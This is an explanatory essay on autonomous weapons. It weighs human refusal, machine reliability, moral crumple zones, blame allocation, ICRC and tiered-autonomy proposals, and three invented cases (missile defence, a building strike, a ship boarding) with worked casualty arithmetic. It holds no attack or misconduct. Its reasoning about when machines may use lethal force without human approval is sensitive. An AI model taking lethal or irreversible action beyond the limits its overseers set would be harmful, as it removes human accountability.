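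### The power to refuse

People can also refuse. Petrov would not confirm an attack that his computer reported, and Scharre's team would not shoot a girl although Scharre believed the law allowed it. An unlawful order can fail if enough of the people it depends on refuse. A programmer can build refusals into software, but whoever controls the software can remove them.

Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. When the US Army surveyed troops in Iraq in 2006, 60% of Marines and 45% of soldiers would not commit to reporting a colleague for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. In experiments on automation bias, people also accepted advice they had the means to reject. But a single refusal could prevent a massacre or a nuclear war, so the average soldier's behaviour may understate the value of having people who can refuse.

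### The case against a fixed rule

Arkin, a roboticist, cites the survey figures in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* to argue for autonomous weapons. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, such as by hitting them or destroying property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better. They could hold fire when unsure because they need not protect themselves. They would feel no anger or fear, and need not distort data to fit an expected attack, as the crew of the Vincennes did. They could also report abuses by the soldiers beside them. He admits that basic problems remain, such as telling fighters from civilians and making clear who is responsible.

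Sparrow objects that "better than human soldiers" is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters is not excused by the fact that others kill three. The objection is right about blame, but a commander choosing between two ways to attack still has to compare their likely results. Article 57 requires attackers to choose methods that minimise civilian harm, so if a machine did kill fewer civilians, attackers would have a legal reason to use it.

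Sparrow accepts that machines might reliably identify targets in narrow settings, such as air combat or attacks on submarines and tanks. Ramos makes a similar distinction between open ocean and close ground combat. Even at sea, though, a machine may not recognise that an enemy is out of the fight, because a warship that has lost its guns can look the same on radar as one that still has them.

Delay can also kill people, since a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. An opponent may not wait for human approval either. Sparrow, who opposes weapons that work without human oversight, predicted in 2007 that once one country had them, every country would have a powerful incentive to follow. A human supervisor is slower than the machine, and an enemy can jam the link between them.

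Owuamanam answers that states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use had spread. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, while speed in air combat can decide who survives. Negotiators are also moving slowly. Jurist reports that government experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. Still, the argument from competition applies mainly to fast fights, since an army usually loses very little by taking an extra hour to decide whether to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow.

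### When a human signature makes things worse

Some critics think that having a person approve strikes they cannot judge is worse than having no person at all. The main idea behind this view comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

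One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct reading of the water level, misjudged it from the level in another tank, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

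Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while that software was driving. News coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to work before the public heard about the accidents.

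Elish's cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not that a nominal reviewer is worse than none. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, even the hurried reviewer cut wrong strikes from 100 to 80. The danger is that others take less care because someone is checking. If the supplier tested less and the program made 130 mistakes, the same reviewer would catch 26 and approve 104, which is more than the 100 wrong strikes from the better-tested program with no reviewer.

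Blame should follow what each person controlled and could have known:

| Who | What they control | When they should answer for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Which evidence to open, and whether to raise a doubt | They skipped a check they had the time and means to make |
| Commander | The decision, the settings, the staff and the pace | They left no time for checks, or ignored a doubt |
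| Data owner | Whether records are correct and current | They left an error that reasonable upkeep would have found |
| Supplier | How the tool works, and what buyers know about its limits | They hid a fault or did not look for it properly |

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), researcher Marta Bo applies similar reasoning to a real case. She argues that if planners used an AI system without making sure its data were recent, that would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Negligence alone is not a war crime, but Bo says gross failures to verify a target can be evidence that someone intended the harm or knowingly risked it. Writing in March from preliminary reports, she thought the failures at Minab were serious enough that it would be hard to argue they were innocent mistakes, though Just Security was more cautious.

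When Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong position, he had weighed the reports and given the order, and he immediately told his commander that the decision was his. At Minab, an analyst, a database office, reviewers and a commander may each have contributed a small part of the mistake. Everyone in that chain was human, but nobody might answer for the deaths. A log of who saw which evidence, and when, would help investigators far more than the final approver's signature.

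### Dividing authority by circumstance

Several proposals let the answer depend on the situation. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) divides weapons by target. It would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The military nature of these objects doesn't change, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC also wants limits on the area, duration and scale of use. However, its main distinction depends on what the weapon targets rather than on who dies. A warship is military by nature but may have 200 people aboard, some of them trying to surrender.

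Annett and Giordano's 2026 model has five levels of autonomy, from software that sorts data for a human decision-maker to systems that act by themselves in complex environments. Commanders require more human involvement when risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. The model has no rule for when risk is high and time is short, as is usually the case in air defence. It also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action, though a second check is most valuable before an irreversible step.

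At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a board uses the agents' observed performance to decide which tasks each may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). In October, every task still had a human in the loop. This approach suits work that recurs every day, because the board can review a long record, but rare events leave no such record.

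A machine could also handle easy cases and hand the hard ones to a person. Sparrow doubts this would work, because recognising a difficult moral question takes as much judgement as answering it. It is safer to switch control back to a person when something measurable happens, such as the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failing a self-test.

### Three invented cases

A ship's crew has 2.5 seconds to decide whether to fire at an apparent incoming missile. Suppose that out of 100 alarms, 95 are missiles and five are friendly jets with two people aboard each. On automatic, the ship shoots down all five jets and lets two missiles through. If the crew must approve each shot, the ship shoots down only one jet but lets 20 missiles through. If each missile that gets through kills ten sailors, 30 people die under automatic fire and 202 die under human approval. The captain should therefore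 allow automatic fire within set limits, and answer for those limits.

**A planned strike on a building.** Software labels a house in a town as an enemy headquarters, and planners want to hit it tomorrow night. There is time to check, the harm could be severe, and nobody can undo the strike. A house is a military target only because of how someone uses it, so the ICRC would not let an autonomous weapon choose it. Only the test of reliability might favour the machine. Even if the program alone would wrongly hit two out of 100 such buildings, and officers who can overrule it would wrongly hit three, a person should still decide, because the program's score does not measure whether the strike is wise. Without recent pictures and enough time to study them, that person would take the blame for a decision they could not properly judge.

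Suppose an intelligence report says a foreign merchant ship is carrying weapons parts. The commander has six hours to decide whether to board it, and the boarding party can turn back until it climbs aboard. Perhaps nobody will get hurt, so a rule based on immediate casualties would allow the machine more freedom, but a rule based on escalation would allow it less, because a mistake could start a war. Annett and Giordano's checkpoints suit this case. A person should decide, after someone independent has read the original intelligence. Software could also be allowed to stop the boarding if the report cites no source, but not to start it. A mistaken stop might cause a few hours' delay or let the cargo through, whereas in the missile case it could lead to the loss of the ship.

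| | Missile | Building | Boarding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from a mistake | High whether or not the ship fires | High | Low at first, extreme if it starts a war |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, and waiting is just as final | No, but planners can usually wait | Until the party boards |
| Time available | 2.5 seconds | A day | Six hours |
| Evidence of reliability | Many trials possible | Some, if testers know the right answers | Almost none |
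| ICRC target rule | Allows automatic fire | Rules out an autonomous weapon | Does not apply |
| Who decides | The captain, beforehand | A person with the evidence | A person, and software may stop it |

### Facts and values

Sharkey (2018) sorts objections to autonomous weapons into three types: that they cannot follow the law of war, that killing requires human judgement in principle, and that they make war more likely or the world less stable. Evidence could in theory settle the first and third, but not the second. To tell what kind of disagreement two people have, one can ask whether they would change their minds if trials showed that machines made half as many mistakes. Arkin's case depends on such results, but Owuamanam's does not.

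In the missile case, the facts nearly settle the question. Automatic fire is the better choice unless killing a friendly airman by mistake is more than 22 times as bad as losing a sailor. In the building case, people could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether having a person decide is worth one extra wrong strike in 100. The boarding case raises mostly a factual question, how likely a mistake is to lead to war, but nobody can measure that likelihood well.

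The argument about competition also mixes questions of fact and values. Whether rivals will use these weapons against people is a question of fact, and the record so far is unclear. Owuamanam points to a report that one such weapon, a drone, was used against people in Libya in 2020, while experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) say no use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly has been confirmed. Whether to hold back if rivals go ahead is partly a question of values, since more soldiers may die as a result.

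Blame involves a similar choice, between punishing an officer unfairly and leaving a death with nobody to answer for it. Researchers can study how often operators take the blame for other people's mistakes, but they cannot settle which outcome is worse. The argument about respect is different because a treaty could change the answer, if Sparrow is right that respect rests partly on convention. Letting a machine choose human targets would be more clearly disrespectful once most states had agreed that it was.
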